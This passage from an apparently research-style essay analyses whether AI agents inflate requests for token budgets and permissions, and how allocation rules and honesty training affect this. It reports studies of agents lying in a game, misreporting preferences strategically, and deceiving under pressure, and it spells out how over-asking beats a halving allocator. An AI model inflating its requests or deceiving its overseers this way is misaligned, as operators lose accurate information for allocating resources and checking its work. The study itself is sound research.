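The task in the earlier example uses 1 million tokens in half of all runs and 2 million in the other half. If an agent earns a reward of 1 for finishing within its budget and nothing otherwise, its expected reward is 0.5 with a budget of 1 million tokens and 1 with a budget of 2 million. If it expects the allocator to grant only half of any request, it should ask for 4 million. Some of the penalties that Lamb and colleagues tested also depend on the share of the budget an agent has used, so a larger budget reduces the penalty for using the same number of tokens.

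A developer could deduct 0.1 from the reward for every million tokens granted. A budget of 2 million would then yield a reward of 0.8 and one of 4 million only 0.6, so the agent would no longer benefit from a surplus. But it would still gain by asking for 4 million to receive 2 million. To remove that gain too, the developer would have to penalize the request itself or change the allocation rule.

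The experiment assigned budgets at random, so the agents had no way to learn that asking for more could help. It is an open question whether agents would learn this if their requests did affect their budgets.

Instructions can have the same effect without any special training. An agent told to keep researching until it is confident has a reason to want a large budget, and one told to finish quickly has a reason to want broad permissions. The evidence of an interest is clearest when the prompt states the payoffs. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, agents raised their reported confidence when the prompt told them they gained by being selected.

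### Whether the allocator has to rely on requests

The operator of a computer system has more alternatives to relying on requests than a supplier does. It can set limits based on past use, as Google's Autopilot does, or grant a small budget and add to it as the work proceeds. It can also adopt the uniform rule, which doesn't reward inflated requests.

These alternatives work best for familiar tasks. A new task has no record of past use, and when an agent pauses halfway through, its own account may be the best evidence of how much work remains. Whoever approves a permission often has little more than the request and the task description. The third premise is therefore most plausible for novel tasks and for permissions. An allocator can also make this premise false more easily than the others, because it can choose a different rule without changing the agent.

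### What a false request costs

Inflated requests seem cheaper for agents than for firms, because somebody else usually pays for the unused tokens. A firm also has a reputation to protect, as Terwiesch and colleagues' study of cancelled orders showed. An agent may exist for only one task, so the allocator can penalize later requests only if it keeps a record for the agent's owner or underlying model.

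However, developers train models to be honest, and a model might avoid false statements even when they carry no penalty. People do this to some extent. In the forecast-sharing experiment, players exaggerated less than they could have without penalty.

Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, offer some evidence from a game. Twenty agents, all running GPT-5 mini, managed industry and armed forces while drawing on a shared natural resource. If the resource ran out, everyone lost. The prompts falsely told the agents they could replenish it. In each of up to 40 rounds, an agent could attack a neighbour to seize some of its industry. In most versions, agents also announced whom they planned to attack in the next round. The researchers counted an announcement as a lie if the agent's next move didn't match it.

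Of about 18,700 announcements, 44% were lies by this definition when the prompt didn't mention lying, and 65% when it allowed lying. Deliberate deception was probably less common than 44%. About a quarter of announcements were threats that agents didn't carry out, and an agent may sensibly call off an attack after seeing its target arm itself. The clearest lies, promises of peace followed by an attack, accounted for only 0.4% to 2% in every condition.

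The increase from 44% to 65% is more informative, because the game was the same. Permission to lie apparently removed some restraint, though the agents may also have read it as a suggestion. Either way, a short addition to the prompt was enough to weaken their restraint. The announcements were about attacks and no allocator was involved, so these rates don't show how often an agent would overstate its need.

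### Whether agents choose with the outcome in view

A language model might request a large amount because large amounts are common in similar texts, regardless of how the request would affect its allocation. If so, changing the allocation rule would not change its requests.

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested whether agents' reports change with the rule used to assign places. In each trial, five agents ranked five places, and the rule assigned one to each agent. The prompt gave each agent its true preferences but let it submit any ranking. The researchers used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, described the places as jobs, high schools or nurseries, and ran 100 trials in each setting.

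One rule was the *Boston mechanism*, which Boston once used to assign students to its public schools. Each school first fills its places with students who ranked it first, and considers other students only if places remain. A student who honestly ranks a popular school first may be rejected and find that their second choice is already full, so it can be safer to rank the second choice first.

Under *deferred acceptance*, a school holds its first applicants provisionally. If a student with higher priority applies after being rejected elsewhere, the school takes that student and releases one with lower priority. Students therefore lose nothing by applying to their favourite school first, and they can't gain by misreporting their preferences.

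The agents often misreported under the Boston mechanism, and those that did generally got places they preferred. Under deferred acceptance, 95% of the agents' rankings were honest in the two sets of preferences that the researchers compared with an earlier experiment on people, where about 55% were honest. Because the agents had the same preferences under both rules, the difference in their honesty between the rules is good evidence that they took the outcome into account.

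A third rule, *efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance*, identifies students who were provisionally accepted by a school, kept someone else out, and later lost the place anyway. It removes those students' claims to that school and runs the procedure again. Misreporting can sometimes help a student under this rule, but it is hard to see when. The share of agents' rankings that were honest fell to 87%, compared with about 70% for people. Few agents gained by misreporting, and many of the misreports backfired.

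People with strong reasoning skills can make the same mistake. In *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (2026), misreports that affected the result under this rule were always harmful, and more cognitively sophisticated participants were more likely to misreport. An agent might similarly inflate a request under a complicated allocation rule because it wrongly suspects that doing so would help.

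Two features of the matching experiment made strategic behaviour easier than it would be in most deployments. Every agent knew all the others' preferences. The agents also sometimes named the rule and its best strategy in their reasoning, although neither was named in the prompts, so they may have remembered them from their training text. They would not have that help with a formula a company had invented for its own scheduler. Agents were also less honest when the prompt described the places as jobs than when it described them as schools or nurseries, even though the incentives were identical.

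### How agents differ from firms

Unlike a supplier dealing with customers, a developer can retrain an agent and read the reasoning it writes before it makes a request. That reasoning is useful but incomplete evidence. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) had four older models write a short plan before bidding in an auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, which makes bidding one's true value the best strategy. When a plan named an amount, the bid nearly always matched it. A developer who reads "I need 50 but will ask for 100" should expect a request for 100.

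A plan without such a sentence is weaker evidence of honesty, because the plan may omit something that influenced the bid. In one condition, the prompt explained that a bid determines whether the bidder wins but not the price it pays. The average error fell from $3.20 to $1.95, yet none of the 600 plans repeated the explanation.

Copies of one model also tend to err together. If ten firms each misjudge their need by 20 units, some too high and some too low, their errors partly cancel and the total is typically wrong by about 63 units. If ten copies of a model all overestimate by 20, the total is wrong by 200. Ezaki and colleagues saw this kind of problem when agents with identical prompts crowded onto one server. But shared behaviour also helps the allocator, because evidence that one copy inflates its requests is evidence about all of them.

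An agent may also be able to start other agents, which makes it easy to place several orders under different names. An allocator that uses the uniform rule therefore has to trace these agents back to the one that started them and apply a single ceiling to the whole group.

The largest difference arises when one owner runs all the agents. Rival retailers want different divisions of the stock, but a single owner wants whichever division does the most good overall. If the owner can get each agent to pursue that goal, the agents have no reason to inflate their requests. In the earlier example, three buyers need 20, 60 and 60 units from a capacity of 100. If each buyer's first missing unit again costs $1, the second $2, and so on, honest requests under the proportional rule lead to a total loss of about $330. If one large buyer asks for 120, it gets all 60 units it needs, but the total loss rises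 to $520.

An agent that cared about the total loss might even understate its need. If the small buyer asked for 9 units instead of 20, the total loss would fall to about $287. But an owner who rewards each agent only for finishing its own task recreates, within one company, the conflict between rival retailers.

### Honesty training instead of incentive design

If developers can make agents honest, an allocator may not need rules that reward honesty. It could also choose the division worth most to the agents as a group, which a rule that leaves agents nothing to gain by lying can't do without payments.

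*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* found that fine-tuning agents for honesty significantly reduced how often they lied when their company had something to gain. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes another method, developed at OpenAI, that trains a model to add a confession after its main answer. The reward for an honest confession is separate from the reward for the task, so the model isn't penalized for admitting misconduct. An allocator could audit an agent with little effort by asking it to confess what it had really needed. But if the allocator used the answer to cut the agent's next budget, the agent would again have a reason to lie.

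An agent that behaves well in ordinary conditions may still lie when lying would help. In *DecepEval*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,532 pairs of tasks, each with a neutral version and one that added pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to deceive or a conflict between goals. In long tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol deceived in 1.5% of neutral cases and 47.8% of the others, while Grok 4.5 went from 3.1% to 99.6%. These figures combine the four kinds of inducement, and the lies were mostly about evidence and completed work. Even so, a developer who tested an agent's honesty only when resources were plentiful could badly misjudge how it would behave in a shortage.

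Telling an agent to be honest is easier than training it to be, but may achieve little. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents had to choose between honesty, confidentiality and completing a task. Of 100 agents, 28 made false claims when the prompt told them to be honest, compared with 30 when it didn't.

Honesty training also has to reach nearly every agent that shares the resource. Under the proportional rule, if one large buyer inflates its request to 120 units and the other two stay honest, the honest buyers' allocations fall from about 14 and 43 units to 10 and 30. Under the uniform rule, the same request would take nothing from them. An allocator that serves other companies' agents can't control how those agents were trained, so incentive design remains useful for protecting honest agents even when they are the majority.

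### Agents that do not calculate

The opposite objection is that incentives can't influence an agent that doesn't work out what they are. The matching experiment gives this some support. Hoshino and colleagues also tested a rule called *top trading cycles*, under which honesty is the best policy, yet agents running Gemini mostly gave honest rankings only 70% to 90% of the time. In the auctions that Zhu and colleagues studied, all four models bid below their true values on average, which could only hurt them. Many of their plans followed the logic of a different auction, in which winners pay their own bids.

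A clearer explanation can help such agents. When older models ranked schools under deferred acceptance, they put 4.2% of school pairs in the wrong order. Adding a short explanation that a rejection only sends a student on to the next choice reduced this to 0.2%. But telling bidders to think about their opponents' actions increased the average error by $0.76. An allocator that uses the uniform rule should therefore tell agents that asking for more than they need won't help them, and should avoid asking them to guess what others will request. Zhu and colleagues found that more capable models already bid close to their true values, so the explanation may matter less for newer agents.

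Incentives can also work through training. The agents that learned to stay within their budgets didn't have to calculate a reward at each step, because training had already made frugal behaviour more likely. Developers could similarly train agents under the allocation rule they will face in use. Otherwise, an agent trained under the proportional rule might keep inflating its requests after a switch to the uniform rule, and take units it couldn't use whenever its need was below the ceiling.
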